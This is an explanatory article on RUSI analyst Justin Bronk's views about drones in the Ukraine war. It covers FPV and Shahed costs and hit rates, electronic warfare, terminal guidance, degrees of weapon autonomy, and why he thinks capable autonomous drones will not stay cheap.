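# Justin Bronk on drones, electronic warfare and autonomy in the war in Ukraine

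## Who Justin Bronk is and what he says cheap drones achieve

Justin Bronk studies air power and military technology at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence think tank in London. Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, he has written on most aspects of the air war there, including the cheap drones that both armies now use in enormous numbers. He argues that drones have become the main source of Russian losses, but also that most of them fail and that one able to do everything enthusiasts expect would no longer be cheap. Commentators tend to pick up only one side of this argument.

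Justin Bronk is Senior Research Fellow for Airpower and Technology at RUSI. His staff profile, *Professor Justin Bronk*, lists his fields as modern air combat, Russian and Chinese fighters and ground-based air defences, uncrewed combat aircraft and new weapons. He also holds a professorship at the Royal Norwegian Air Force Academy, wrote his doctorate at King's College London on the development of British combat aircraft, and flies light aircraft and gliders. He sits on the editorial board of a technical journal run by a Ukrainian armed forces research institute, which suggests he has contacts and some access there.

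*Mass Precision Strike* (Bronk and Watling, 2024), which Bronk wrote with his RUSI colleague Jack Watling, gives the fullest account of how he works. They describe experimenting with most classes of military drone in NATO service, visiting factories and test units, inspecting captured Russian and Iranian drones, watching Ukrainian crews in combat, and interviewing manufacturers, operators and the troops who try to stop drones. They could not attribute many of their data points because of military and commercial secrecy. They looked for public sources that gave the same figures where they could.

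This kind of evidence is better for describing equipment than for measuring rates. Bronk can examine a captured Shahed to see which antennas it carries, without relying on a ministry's account. But the best-known number in the paper, that about one FPV drone in five reaches a target, comes from interviews with the Ukrainian General Staff in November 2023. Bronk and Watling do not say how many launches it covers or define reaching a target, so outsiders cannot recompute it or tell how much it varied between units. Nearly all their witnesses to combat are also on one side of the war. *The Evolution of Russia’s Precision Strike*, by two other RUSI researchers, Kaushal and Cranny-Evans (2026), relies instead on public strike data, Russian military writing and interviews with six people. Readers can check more of that work, though it contains less from the front.

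An FPV ("first-person view") drone is a small, cheap attack drone that a pilot steers into a vehicle or a person while watching live video from its camera. A one-way attack drone is bigger and flies much further, often hundreds of kilometres, to explode on a target that planners chose before launch. The best-known is the Iranian-designed Shahed-136, which Russia builds as the Geran-2. A loitering munition is a small aircraft with a warhead that can circle over an area until a target appears. The labels overlap. Bronk and Watling call the Russian Lancet a one-way attack drone, while most writers class it as a loitering munition.

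All of these weapons are vulnerable to electronic warfare, the use of radio energy to detect, disrupt or deceive an enemy's communications, navigation and sensors, and to protect one's own. Jamming overwhelms a receiver with radio noise. It can block the pilot's commands on the control frequency, or prevent the drone from finding its position by blocking satellite-navigation signals, which are very faint when they arrive from orbit. In spoofing, the defender transmits false navigation signals so that the drone calculates the wrong position and steers by it.

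### The price of an FPV drone and the abilities of a Lancet

Bronk and Watling estimated in early 2024 that an FPV drone with an anti-tank grenade attached cost about $800 to $1,800, and that roughly one in five reached a target. They blamed uneven manufacturing, the skill needed to fly the drones, and jamming of the control link, which was heavy enough for large parts of the day that crews could not use FPVs at all. Crews often needed several hits to destroy an armoured vehicle. The drones' simple radios also interfered with one another, so Ukrainian teams often had to stay 500 metres apart, which made it hard to bring many drones to one place at once.

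More reliable FPVs were appearing at around $3,000, but Bronk and Watling judged that FPVs worked mainly when the enemy chose to switch off its jammers. The enemy often does this because jamming also disrupts its own radios, and a powerful jammer is easy to locate and shell. Bronk and Watling thought the FPV was useful for a small infantry unit but too unreliable to build a force around.

They compare it with the Lancet-3M, which carries a 5 kg armour-piercing warhead. The Lancet's control link uses two frequencies, with a third in reserve. The Lancet is also large enough to work with a relay drone, and it can steer itself onto a marked target in the final dive. The figures below are theirs.

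| Weapon | Unit price | Range | Launches per armoured target |
|---|---|---|---|
| FPV drone with grenade | $800–1,800 | short | about five per hit, and several hits |
| Lancet-3M | about $30,000 | about 35 km | two or three |
| Javelin, a US anti-tank missile | about $170,000 | 1.2–4 km | close to one |

They complain that public discussion takes its prices from the first row and its abilities from the second, then adds networked AI. A planner who does this is assuming a weapon that doesn't exist, one that costs $1,000, flies 35 km and is unaffected by jamming. Designers can't solve this by improving the Lancet indefinitely. Bronk and Watling estimate that with a missile-class warhead, a rocket motor and a tougher control link, it would cost about $200,000 and closely resemble Spike NLOS, an existing Israeli missile.

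However, stopping a Russian company with FPVs would not cost more than stopping it with Lancets. Bronk and Watling budget 20 Lancets, or $600,000, to stop a company with about ten armoured vehicles, and they assume that disabling four to six of the vehicles is enough. If three FPV hits disable one vehicle (they say only that it takes "multiple hits"), stopping five would take fifteen hits and about 75 launches, at a cost of $60,000 to $135,000. But those 75 drones would have to come from teams 500 metres apart and arrive while the column crosses the last few kilometres, at a time when jamming allows flying.

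These findings are from the winter of 2023–24, and hit rates have changed since. Some FPVs now use a trailing optical fibre instead of a radio link, so they cannot be jammed. A Ukrainian commander cited by Flaig in *What will come next in Ukraine's drone war?*, an article for the magazine *Professional Engineering*, put their chance of striking a target at 50%. If that figure and the earlier one in five are both about right, jamming explains many of the 2024 failures but not all, because half of the fibre-optic drones still miss. A single hit also still has little effect. In Euromaidan Press' *Storm a treeline?*, from May 2026, a member of a Ukrainian drone battalion says that ten FPV strikes on strong cover may achieve nothing, and that one sortie by a heavy bomber drone does more.

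### How a weapon that mostly misses came to cause most of the losses

By the summer of 2025, Bronk was describing drones as the primary source of losses among Russian soldiers and vehicles. In the essay where he made this claim, RUSI's *NATO Should Not Replace Traditional Firepower with ‘Drones’* (2025), he also wrote that in most cases only a small fraction of the drones Ukraine launched reached their targets, and that fewer still did decisive damage.

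Both statements can be true because Ukraine uses so many drones. The Australian Army Research Centre estimates that Ukraine produced about 5,000 drones in 2022 and 4.5 million FPVs in 2025. If only 2% of those FPVs hit something, that is 90,000 hits in a year.

Bronk cautions that this finding may not apply as well elsewhere, because drones did this damage to an army that minefields had already slowed and that artillery, guided rockets and glide bombs had forced to disperse. Ukraine also turned to drones partly because it was short of men, shells and conventional equipment. He reports that many Ukrainian commanders still value anti-tank missiles and specialised artillery rounds for stopping an assault, since these respond faster and knock out vehicles more reliably than drones.

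The figures for Ukrainian casualties support him here. Bronk told Flaig that the previous month had been the first in which drones caused more Ukrainian casualties than artillery did. Flaig's article is undated, but it mentions strike figures for July and a war more than three and a half years old, so the month was probably in the summer or early autumn of 2025. Ukraine had already been inflicting most of the casualties on Russian forces with drones "for quite a while". Both armies had plenty of drones, but the Russians had more artillery to fire, so drones overtook artillery later as a cause of Ukrainian casualties. The share of casualties an army inflicts with drones therefore depends on its other weapons as well as on how good its drones are.

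Evidence from 2026 does not show whether the Russian mix has shifted further. Kaushal and Cranny-Evans found in August that drones and precision targeting had not replaced Russian artillery, and that Russia could still mass its guns where it wanted to advance. In Kyiv Independent's *Ukrainian drones killing Russian troops faster than Moscow can replace them*, a Ukrainian drone commander claimed that drones had killed or disabled at least 8,776 more Russian soldiers since the start of winter than Moscow had replaced. This is the Ukrainian military's own count, and it comes without the share of casualties caused by any other weapon.

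### The Shahed and the logic of the salvo

Long-range drones do a different job. The basic Shahed-136 has no sensor for finding a target, so its crew loads coordinates before launch. It flies there on a propeller engine at up to about 185 km/h, taking more than two and a half hours to reach a target 500 km away. It can therefore hit power stations, depots and factories, but not targets that move. Bronk and Watling note that with a 50 kg warhead, the drone has to land within several metres to reliably damage a specific installation.

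The first models cost more than $30,000. Russia then hardened and upgraded the design over several versions, and Bronk and Watling put the later production cost at around $80,000, without citing a source. Other estimates are much lower. *Russian Drone Warfare Destruction Development Defence and Deterrence* (2025), a paper from Carleton University in Canada, repeats an estimate of $35,000 for a Russian-built Geran-2 from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. A salvo of 500 costs $40 million at $80,000 each, or $17.5 million at $35,000 each.

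Both sides send such drones individually against many scattered targets, none of which would justify an expensive cruise missile. The defender must then either spread air defences thinly or accept steady damage. Both sides also time large numbers of drones to reach one well-defended place together.

A massed salvo works even when the defenders shoot most of it down. Each drone is an easy target for a modern short-range system, but crews cannot ignore it because it could wreck a transformer or a parked aircraft. A launcher holds a limited number of missiles ready to fire. Once they are gone, whatever arrives before the reload gets through, including any cruise missiles the attacker has sent behind the drones. Decoys add to the problem because they draw fire and cost the sender very little.

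On the night of 2 June 2026, for example, Russia launched 656 drones and 73 missiles, and Ukraine downed or suppressed 602 of the drones (92%) and 40 of the missiles (55%), according to Ukrainian air force figures cited in *Beyond 2019* (Ryan, 2026), a paper on British counter-drone policy. CSIS's *The New Salvo War* attributes the strain on defences more to the mix of threats than to their volume, since each type calls for a different defence.

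Bronk updated his account in RUSI's *Four Years On*, published in the summer of 2026. He describes several massed Russian strikes a week, which generally open with many hundreds of Geran-2 drones, jet-powered Geran-3 drones and Gerbera decoys. Tens of cruise missiles follow closely, along with a third to a half as many ballistic missiles. He puts Russian production of one-way attack drones at more than 6,000 a month.

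In his account, Ukraine responded by no longer using good missiles on cheap drones. Deep belts of mobile teams with machine guns, anti-aircraft cannon, shoulder-fired missiles and interceptor drones now bring down most of the Gerans and Gerberas that Ukraine destroys. Each team covers a small area and is unlikely to meet any particular drone, so Ukraine needs a great many teams spread deep across the country. Fighters are a poor substitute because they use too many flying hours and missiles. Ukrainian F-16s have shot down well over 2,500 of these drones, but Bronk calls that rate of use unsustainable.

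The interceptor drone, a small, fast drone that chases larger drones and rams them or blows them up, did most to change the economics. A typical model cost about $2,300, according to Kyiv Independent's *As Russia turns to jet-powered drones, Ukraine scrambles for new interceptor tech*. A Patriot missile costs more than $5 million, according to The War Zone's *Inside Ukraine’s Interceptor Drone Innovations Swatting Down Thousands Of Russian Shaheds*. Euromaidan Press' *Russia turns to 500-km/h Geran-4 jet drones* cites an adviser to Ukraine's defence minister, who said in June 2026 that interceptors were bringing down about half of incoming Shahed-type drones, up from about 10% over the winter. Russia's drone launches peaked at nearly 7,500 in May, and the Kyiv Independent put Ukraine's best interception rate at around 95%.

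Ukraine also fires salvos, and larger ones. Moscow counted 1,336 drones in a single attack in mid-November, according to ABC News' *Ukraine fires 1,336 drones into Russia in one of war's largest attacks* (2026). Bronk thinks only a handful of every several hundred drones usually get through. Oil and gas sites burn so readily that a handful is often enough, and the need to guard them all over Russia has pulled air defences away from the front. He makes the same point in The Independent's *How Ukraine’s new drone tactics are causing chaos for the Russian army* (2026), where he credits the deep strikes with making more medium-range attacks possible. He and Watling predicted this effect in 2024.

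### Jets against cheap interceptors

Ukraine's advantage over the Geran-2 lasted until about midsummer. Russia had already been developing jet-powered versions, and Ukrainian interceptors had managed to catch the first of them, the Geran-3. The Geran-4 reaches about 500 km/h and the Geran-5 about 600. A Ukrainian air force spokesman told the Kyiv Independent that Russia sent five times as many jets in July as in June. Propeller types still outnumbered jets overall in August, according to the defence publisher Janes (2026), though jets made up as much as two-thirds of some strikes.

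Ukraine's best missiles already shoot down cruise missiles, so speed does little against them. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine spent three years learning to catch Russian drones* explains that speed defeats the cheap layer of the defence, which had made the whole affordable. The pattern of attack also changed, with groups of three or four jet drones, sometimes as many as ten, reaching Kyiv roughly every half hour, according to Meduza's *Why Russia’s jet-powered Geran drones are so hard to shoot down* (2026). On 27 August the city spent 15 hours under air-raid alert. Ukraine had shot down 95–98% of propeller-driven Shaheds in the winter; on 31 August it stopped 79% of all the drones sent.

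In RUSI's *Russia's New Cruise Missiles and the Rapid Iteration Trap*, Robert Tollast traces the surge to years of industrial preparation in Russia. He reports that Ukrainian analysts predicted it in early 2025, when most effort was still going into catching propeller drones, and that they were ignored. Ukraine put its first jet-powered interceptor into service on 21 August, but an official quoted by Meduza said the country had only a few hundred drones able to catch the newest Gerans.

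By November, Russia was getting two or three times as many drones past Ukraine's defences as in May, with fewer launches. *Ukrainian Armed Forces OWA UAV attacks in Russia* (Owl Insight, 2026), a monthly tally of both sides' strikes, counts 6,421 Russian drones in November, with 707 in the largest salvo. About 44% were jets. Ukraine shot down 5,284 of the drones, so 1,137 got through. In May, with more drones in the air and interception near 95%, the number would have been about 375, or perhaps 600 at the interception rate of 2 June. Some of these drones were decoys, and those that got through did not necessarily hit anything. *Більшість дронів, якими вночі РФ атакувала Україну* (Kostenko, 2026) reports that Ukraine downed 101 of 140 drones in an overnight attack on the last weekend of November, when most of the drones were jets.

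Whether the jet is also better value than the Geran-2 depends on the Geran-2's price, which is disputed. Lesia Bidochko, in EPIK's *Infrastructure mission kill* (2026), puts the newer jets at around $100,000 each and says that Ukraine intercepts about 60% of Geran-4s, against 85–90% of the older types. On those figures, Russia pays about $250,000 for each Geran-4 that gets through. If a Geran-2 costs $80,000, which is Bronk and Watling's figure, each one that gets through costs Russia $530,000 to $800,000, more than twice as much as the jet. If it costs $35,000, the CSIS figure, the range is $230,000 to $350,000, about the same as the jet.

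In his summer commentary, Bronk mentions the Geran-3 but says little about jet drones as a separate problem; the surge in their use was only beginning. His earlier work with Watling partly fits the new drones. In 2024 they advised keeping the cost of a long-range strike drone below $100,000 and making its navigation easy to change. The Geran-4 costs about that much. They also expected that drones cheap enough to fire in bulk would probably lack very high speed in the final approach and would stay fairly easy to shoot down one at a time. That was right for the Geran-2. By August 2026, Russia was building about 3,000 Geran-4s and Geran-5s a month, according to Ukrainian military intelligence.

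## How jamming pushes guidance onto the drone

Guns and interceptors have to hit a drone to stop it, whereas a jammer only has to cut off the signals it depends on. Much of the new equipment on drones is there to get round jamming. In *Protecting the Force from Uncrewed Aerial Systems*, a companion paper on defence published in October 2024, Watling and Bronk accept that well-made drones can get past jamming along much of the front. They still want every platoon to carry electronic countermeasures, because jamming stops the simplest drones and forces the enemy to pay for better ones. This leaves guns and interceptors with fewer targets, and the drones that resist jamming are not necessarily harder to shoot down.

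### The two signals a jammer attacks

The defender attacks different signals depending on the drone. An FPV pilot steers by video and doesn't need the drone's coordinates, so the defender has to cut the control link. The basic Geran-2 flies without a pilot, so the defender has to corrupt its satellite navigation.

Both kinds of jamming act on the receiver, which has to pick the genuine signal out of everything that reaches its antenna. Its ability to do so depends on how strong the signal and the noise are when they arrive. In open air, a radio signal weakens with the square of the distance. Suppose a pilot and a jammer transmit at equal power on the same frequency. When the drone is 1 km from the pilot and 10 km from the jammer, the pilot's signal arrives 100 times stronger than the noise. Once the drone has crossed the front and the distances are reversed, the noise is 100 times stronger.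 Hills and trees make this worse, because the link needs a clear line of sight and an attacking drone flies low.

Bronk and Watling note that a drone can often still send data after it stops receiving commands, because the noise swamps the drone's receiver and not the one on the ground. The pilot may therefore still see video from a drone that no longer responds.

Satellite navigation is even easier to jam. GPS satellites orbit about 20,000 km up, so a jammer 20 km from the drone is a thousand times closer, and watt for watt its signal arrives about a million times stronger. The receiver works out its position by comparing time-stamped signals from at least four satellites. A jammer can hide the time stamps with noise or spoof the receiver by sending false ones.

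### Why jamming has gaps

Bronk and Watling say an army will rarely jam all the satellite navigation systems (GPS, Galileo, BeiDou and GLONASS) at once, because it usually needs one of them to locate its own equipment. They also conclude that because the enemy can locate and shell a jammer, no single one can run continuously, and several dispersed jammers have to take turns.

A drone can use these gaps, such as by getting a new position fix when the jamming stops. But Bronk and Watling describe a drone that needs satellites as "hostage to the enemy's risk calculus", because the defender decides when the gaps occur. A commander who sees a large enough threat can keep jamming and accept the loss of satellite navigation for an hour.

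### Keeping the pilot connected

One response to jamming is to use a better radio. Some radios hop rapidly between frequencies so that a jammer cannot easily follow, and others accept commands only from one direction. The Lancet compares the messages it receives on two frequencies and, if they differ, uses a third to decide which is genuine.

The enemy learns to counter each of these. Some specialised Russian jammers can track the pattern of a hopping signal. In mid-2023, according to Bronk and Watling, a new control or navigation system worked best for about two weeks, then lost effectiveness over the next four. Six to twelve weeks after its first use, the other side had enough data to begin jamming or spoofing it along the whole front.

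Another response is to move the transmitter closer. A relay drone flying near the attack drone repeats the pilot's commands from a short distance, so a jammer needs far more power to drown them out. A relay at high altitude can also transmit over hills, and if the enemy shoots it down, another drone can climb to replace it. This takes more expensive radios and crews who know how to set up the network. A satellite link is also hard to jam, but it needs a stabilised antenna that only larger drones can carry, and its delay makes it better suited to sending new orders than to steering.

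Russia has worked on radio links as well as autonomy. In his RUSI commentary on jet drones, Robert Tollast describes Geran-2s with mesh-network radios, which pass data from one drone to the next, and salvos that include radio relay drones. Russian crews have also flown Geran-2s as FPVs on the battlefield. Some designers therefore respond to jamming by repairing the connection rather than adding autonomy, because they find it easier.

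Optical fibre is the most complete fix for a jammed radio link. The drone unwinds the fibre as it flies, and the fibre carries commands to the drone and video back to the operator. Both armies have used such drones since 2024. Flaig reports that they made up about 10% of Ukrainian drone production in 2025, and that a canister normally holds 5 to 20 km of fibre, though some have reportedly carried 41 km.

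If a fibre-optic cable gives the pilot a clear picture and full control until impact, the drone hardly needs to steer itself. That is a good argument against autonomy within the cable's reach. Greg Bagwell, a former senior RAF commander, told Flaig that the defence against a fibre-optic drone is to sit behind nets or other physical barriers.

However, the fibre is fragile, and it leaves a trail across the fields to the crew's launch site. Each drone also needs a pilot for the whole flight. Fibre reduces the need for autonomy near the front but does little elsewhere, and it is no help to a Geran flying to a power station 500 km away.

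### Finding the way without satellites

A long-range drone that loses satellite navigation usually falls back on inertial navigation. A computer uses instrument readings of direction, speed and height to work out how far the drone has moved from a known starting point. Small errors accumulate, so if the heading is wrong by one degree throughout, the drone will be about 1.7 km off course after 100 km.

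It therefore needs an occasional outside check. Bronk and Watling list several, including a satellite fix during a gap in the jamming and a bearing on civilian phone masts. A drone with a camera and a stored map can match the rivers, roads and forests below it to the map. With a laser rangefinder, it can match the rise and fall of the ground to the map instead. One drone in a group might climb high enough to fix its position by the stars and pass the correction to the others.

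All of these methods depend on conditions. Low cloud and flat or snow-covered ground defeat the laser method, and star-sighting needs a clear night. Bronk and Watling also judge that such methods generally bring a weapon over its target but not accurately enough for a precise hit. A warhead as small as the Geran-2's needs that precision, so a drone that can cross the country without satellites still needs some way to aim at the end of its flight.

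### One attack, with and without terminal guidance

FPV drones have the same problem on a smaller scale. Suppose one is flying at 100 km/h towards an armoured vehicle that carries a small jammer. At 300 metres, with eleven seconds left to fly, the jammer's noise overpowers the pilot's signal and the pilot can no longer correct the course. If the vehicle is moving at 30 km/h, it covers 90 metres in that time, and the drone hits empty ground or crashes. Flaig reports that small, low-powered jammers increasingly cut the link this way, just before the final descent.

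With terminal guidance, the pilot marks the vehicle on the screen while the link still works. A computer on the drone finds the marked object in each new video frame and steers towards it. When the link fails at 300 metres, the drone keeps steering because the camera and computer are both on board. Bronk told Flaig that this "automatic terminal homing" lets the drone navigate towards a box or shape the operator has selected, even if the connection is lost.

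The method requires the pilot to recognise and mark the vehicle before jamming cuts the link, so a longer-range jammer leaves less time to do it. Watling and Bronk expect smoke to remain highly effective, even against future drones that choose targets with AI, provided the vehicle's crew is warned in time. Once the link is lost, nobody can call off the attack if the marked vehicle turns out to be an ambulance.

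### Four degrees of autonomy

Writers use "autonomous" for all of these drones, which hides a large difference in how much a person decides.

| Degree | What a person chooses | What the weapon does without a link | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flying to fixed coordinates | a point on the map | navigates there | basic Geran-2 |
| Homing on a chosen object | one object, seen on video | follows the object and hits it | FPV with terminal guidance |
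| Searching an area | an area and a type of target | finds and selects an object | Harpy, an Israeli drone that seeks out radars |
| Coordinating with others | a task for the group | shares data and divides up roles or targets | some Russian anti-ship missiles |

The main moral and legal boundary is between homing, where a person has looked at a particular vehicle and decided to attack it, and searching, where a person has decided only that vehicles of a certain kind in a certain place are targets.

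Coordination can accompany any of the other three. Bronk and Watling point to Russian anti-ship missiles that fly in a group, with one climbing to look for targets while most of the others stay just above the waves. They say swarming does not depend on advances in AI.

In practice, software can blur the boundary. *The Three Developments Pushing Autonomy in UAVs* (Lange, 2026) describes how terminal guidance works on Ukrainian interceptor drones. The onboard software locks onto an enemy drone once its confidence passes a set threshold. The pilot can then start the final attack, but if the connection fails, the software starts it automatically. So although a person flies the interceptor towards the target, the software picks out the object and may also start the attack. A mistake is unlikely to kill a bystander in an empty night sky, but that risk would be greater if the same software were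 used against targets on a road.

### Brimstone and the age of the idea

Bronk once named Brimstone, a missile Britain gave to Ukraine, as the nearest thing to a fully autonomous weapon in the war. RUSI's *Ukraine drone warfare reignites the race for killer robots* reproduces his remarks from The Telegraph. He said that operators assign a "target grid", and that the missiles find and kill tanks or other vehicles inside it and communicate with one another to avoid hitting the same target twice.

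The page is undated, but the remark probably dates from 2022 or early 2023, because Britain began supplying Brimstone in the spring of 2022 and the article says experts believed Ukraine had received the first version. The remark predates most of the AI-guided drones now at the front, so it does not assess them.

By the definitions above, Brimstone searches an area and selects its own targets. If the missiles exchange data as Bronk said, they also coordinate. That makes them more autonomous than most of the drones that newspapers call AI weapons, although Brimstone entered British service in 2005. In 2025 Bagwell told Flaig that "the next step" was a drone that could take a list of target types and find them, which Brimstone was already doing, according to Bronk.

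The old missile and the new drone therefore differ in how they recognise targets, not in how much freedom they have. Brimstone searches with a small radar and compares the echoes with stored patterns of armoured vehicles. This test is narrow but works at night and through smoke. An AI-guided drone usually relies on a camera and on software trained with large numbers of images. It can learn to recognise many more kinds of object, and engineers can retrain it as the enemy's equipment changes. But Bronk and Watling warn that decoys and camouflage can fool image recognition unless a person or outside data helps it.

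A missile reaches its grid soon after launch, while the commander's information about the area is still current. But a drone that can search for half an hour may come across people and vehicles that nobody knew about when it took off.

### What was in combat use by late 2026

Drones have routinely flown to fixed coordinates since the first Shaheds, and by 2026 homing on a chosen object had also become common. In RUSI's *Views from Ukraine on Digitalised Warfare* (26 November), Noah Sylvia reports that Ukrainian systems frequently use machine vision to identify and track objects in video, and that fairly simple AI models help drones navigate without satellites. He adds that they rarely do more than this in combat.

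NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) reports that dozens of Ukrainian units use one such drone, the Lupynis-10-TFL-1. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, who runs the company that makes it, told NPR that far superior capabilities can make a side "10,000 times more effective", which is a manufacturer's slogan rather than a measured hit rate.

The software has also begun to find targets before the pilot does. An enthusiast quoted in an October Radio Svoboda report on the Ukrainian army's use of AI says that the pilot may not even see the target, while the AI spots it from a kilometre away and puts a box around it. That range would help with the weak point of terminal guidance, because the drone could lock on before it came close to a small jammer.

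Russia uses machine vision too. McAuliffe (2026) writes in *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones* that both armies have deployed drones that use AI to recognise targets, navigate and guide themselves in, but that fully autonomous drones do not yet dominate the battlefield. The Russian type that has drawn most attention is the V2U, a small attack drone. Ukrainian military intelligence said in 2025 that it could search for and select targets by itself, using a computer module made by the American company Nvidia. Poda (2026), in *How AI is fighting in the war in Ukraine*, also mentions Russian drones that used AI to pick their own targets. Russia has therefore probably used drones in combat that search an area for targets by themselves, but these accounts do not establish that it does so routinely or that the drones work well.

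Single successes and announcements call for more caution. *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026) describes a Swedish drone that chose a target and bombed it, relying on a map that a person had drawn. This resembles Brimstone's grid, and one successful strike is little evidence of reliability. In June, Lange reported that Ukraine's defence minister had announced a fixed-wing interceptor that plans and flies its own route, leaving only the choice of target to the operator. The announcement is not evidence that the interceptor has been used at the front.

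There is even less evidence of swarms. Bronk and Watling count drones as a swarm only if at least four of them coordinate their behaviour in flight. The mesh radios on the Geran-2 let drones pass data along, but relaying a pilot's commands does not meet that standard.

Sky Sentinel, a Ukrainian gun turret built to shoot down drones, can in theory engage targets by itself. Sylvia found that crews rarely, if ever, let it do so, and that technicians and users called the function immature and largely ineffective because they lacked good data to train it. People operate the turrets by remote control instead.

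Lange says that interceptors' guidance improved faster than that of FPVs because Russia builds only a few types of long-range drone and the sky is a simple background. But Sylvia says that Russia's drones change too quickly for the turret's software to keep up. Timing may explain part of this difference, since Lange wrote in June, before the surge in jets. The tasks also differ, because an interceptor's software steers onto a drone after a pilot has flown the interceptor close to it, while an autonomous turret has to find the target, track it and open fire on its own.

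## Why Bronk thinks capable autonomy will not stay cheap

A drone needs little beyond the camera it already carries to steer itself for the last few seconds of an attack, but it needs much more to find its own targets at night and under jamming, and Bronk expects that to raise its price. He already doubted the promise of cheap drones before the full-scale invasion. *Necessary Heresies* (Bronk and Watling, 2021) aims to challenge popular stories about technology in British defence, and Bronk's own chapter is titled "Swarming Munitions, UAVs and the Myth of Cheap Mass" (UAVs, or uncrewed aerial vehicles, are drones). Cheap mass is the idea that an army can make up for a shortage of expensive weapons with very large numbers of inexpensive ones.

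In their 2024 paper, Bronk and Watling complained that writers describe a four-rotor drone costing about $2,500 and then credit it with abilities it could not have for less than about $80,000. The difference pays for a better computer, battery, sensors and radio links, and for enough lift to carry them. Bronk told Flaig in 2025 that more advanced autonomy needs more processing and better sensors, particularly at night or in bad weather, so designers run into "fundamental constraints" of weight, space, power and computing. "You're probably not talking about $500 things anymore," he said. Flaig, not Bronk, adds that such drones could cost hundreds of thousands or even millions of dollars.

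### Sensors, power and weight

The mobile-phone industry has made daylight cameras cheap. Flying at night requires a thermal camera, which Bronk and Watling expected to be the most expensive part of a $2,500 scout drone for infantry platoons. Neither kind of camera can see through cloud, fog, snow or heavy rain. Radar can, and a small radar seeker can also search for vehicles by itself, as the Brimstone missile's does. But such a seeker costs far more than a camera, uses more power and needs cooling.

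Resisting jamming requires still more equipment. Bronk and Watling doubt an army could afford to lose large numbers of drones with inertial navigation, because the instruments are expensive. They give a price of up to $200,000 for a reconnaissance drone that could navigate by matching the ground to a stored map and locate targets 70 km behind the front. The expensive parts are the radio, the map-matching computer and the stabilised camera.

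The drone also has to lift all of this. Extra weight requires more power and so a bigger battery, which adds more weight. Suppose each added gram needs another half gram of battery and frame to carry it, that half gram needs a further quarter gram, and so on. Then 100 grams of electronics add 200 grams to the drone in total. If each gram needs 0.8 grams of support, the total is 500 grams. Batteries are worse than fuel here because they don't get lighter as they drain.

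A unit willing to fly only on clear days can avoid much of this expense. Bronk and Watling assume that units can't accept this limit, because they are asking what an army could depend on as a core weapon. For that role they want drones that work at night, in bad weather, in extreme temperatures and under jamming. Ukraine has done much of its damage with FPVs that fall well short of this standard, so someone who wants a useful extra weapon can accept Bronk and Watling's engineering argument and still buy cheap drones.

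### Protecting an expensive drone

Once a drone carries expensive parts, its owner loses more when the enemy shoots it down. Bronk and Watling argue that this strengthens the case for a better engine or a tougher airframe, which raises the price again. If better protection cut the share of drones shot down from half to a quarter, for example, 50% more would get through. The protection would then be worth up to half the price of the drone, or $500 on a $1,000 drone and $10,000 on a $20,000 one.

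This makes each drone more expensive but not necessarily worse value, since the owner pays less for each one that arrives. But a fixed budget buys fewer drones, which matters if the aim is to make the defenders run out of missiles. As the drone's price approaches that of a guided missile, the army could buy the missile instead.

Russia has made its Gerans somewhat more complex. Tollast's RUSI commentary on jet drones mentions armour, rear-facing cameras for avoiding interceptors, and air-to-air missiles, which proved ineffective. In RUSI's *Order Missiles and Bombs to Increase European Combat Air Mass, Not Drones* (2026), Bronk put the simplest one-way attack drones at about $25,000 each, and those with jet engines, or with electronic warfare or communications equipment, at well over $150,000. He wrote that a wave of 500 can easily cost more than $35 million, as much as a salvo of advanced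 cruise missiles that carry better warheads and are harder to stop.

He gives no source for these prices, and his figure for jets is well above Bidochko's estimate of around $100,000. The money also paid for speed and radio equipment more than for autonomy, so the Geran is better evidence that capability is expensive than that autonomy is. Russia did not end up with fewer drones either, since a government willing to spend more can have better drones and more of them. According to Tollast, Geran-2 attacks reached about 1,000 a week in March 2025, and by May 2026 Russia was launching about 1,700 long-range drones a week, including decoys.

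### What a hit costs

Whether guidance is worth its price depends on how many more drones hit. The cost per hit is the drone's price divided by its probability of hitting, so a $1,000 drone that hits 20% of the time costs $5,000 per hit. If guidance raises the rate to 50%, the drone can cost up to $2,500 without raising the cost per hit, which makes the guidance worth up to $1,500 per drone.

If guidance raises the probability of a hit from p to q on a drone that costs C, it is worth up to C × (q/p − 1). The example uses Bronk and Watling's estimate of a 20% hit rate for early FPVs and the Ukrainian commander's figure of 50% for fibre-optic drones. It is illustrative, and other assumptions give very different answers.

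| Assumption, for a $1,000 drone | Most that guidance can add to the price |
|---|---|
| Hit rate rises from 20% to 50% | $1,500 |
| Hit rate rises from 20% to only 30% | $500 |
| Drone already hits 50% of the time and improves to 60% | $200 |
| Rate rises from 20% to 50%, but a smaller warhead means four hits per kill instead of three | $875 |
| Rate rises from 20% to 50%, and each launch also costs $1,000 in crew time and transport | $3,000 |
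| Hit rate rises from 20% to 100% | $4,000 |

The hit rate might reach only 30% if most misses come from poor manufacturing, or from pilots who never get close enough to mark a target. The enemy could also lower the rate later. If an army pays the full $1,500 and smoke and decoys then cut the rate from 50% to 30%, each hit costs about $8,300. That is two-thirds more than with the plain drone, assuming the plain drone still hits 20% of the time.

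Every failed flight takes up a crew's time and exposes them to fire, so an army short of soldiers should pay more for guidance than the price of the drone alone would suggest. Bronk and Watling counted only the cost of munitions when they worked out what it would take to stop a Russian company.

Even guidance that never missed would be worth only $4,000 on this drone. An $80,000 drone would have to do something the cheap one can't, such as reach a target far behind the front, because hitting more often would not justify its price. But a guidance module that costs a few hundred dollars pays for itself after quite a small improvement in accuracy.

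### The case against swarms

In a civilian light show, a computer on the ground tracks and directs every drone, so the drones can be very simple. Bronk and Watling point out that in a war, hills and jamming would interrupt the signals, and the enemy would strike the ground station and disable the whole group. Each drone in a military swarm therefore needs its own sensors, a fast link that resists jamming, and a computer that can combine its sensor data with data from the other drones. An army that relies on swarming also needs more of these expensive drones, because enough of them have to reach the target together every time. Bronk and Watling concluded that swarms would probably be uneconomical except for breaking into defended territory on the first night of a campaign.

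Swarms appeal mainly because they can overwhelm air defences. A Gepard, a German anti-aircraft gun on a tracked vehicle, has to turn its turret towards each threat, so it struggles when drones arrive from several sides at once. But Russia already does this with ordinary Shaheds, by timing the launches and planning the routes so that the drones converge.

This kind of planning works only against fixed sites. Mobile air defences would be a better reason to build a swarm, but the drones would need seekers to find them, and Bronk and Watling think seekers would raise each drone's price to many times that of a basic Shahed. As a cheaper alternative, they suggest having a reconnaissance drone mark the target for the others.

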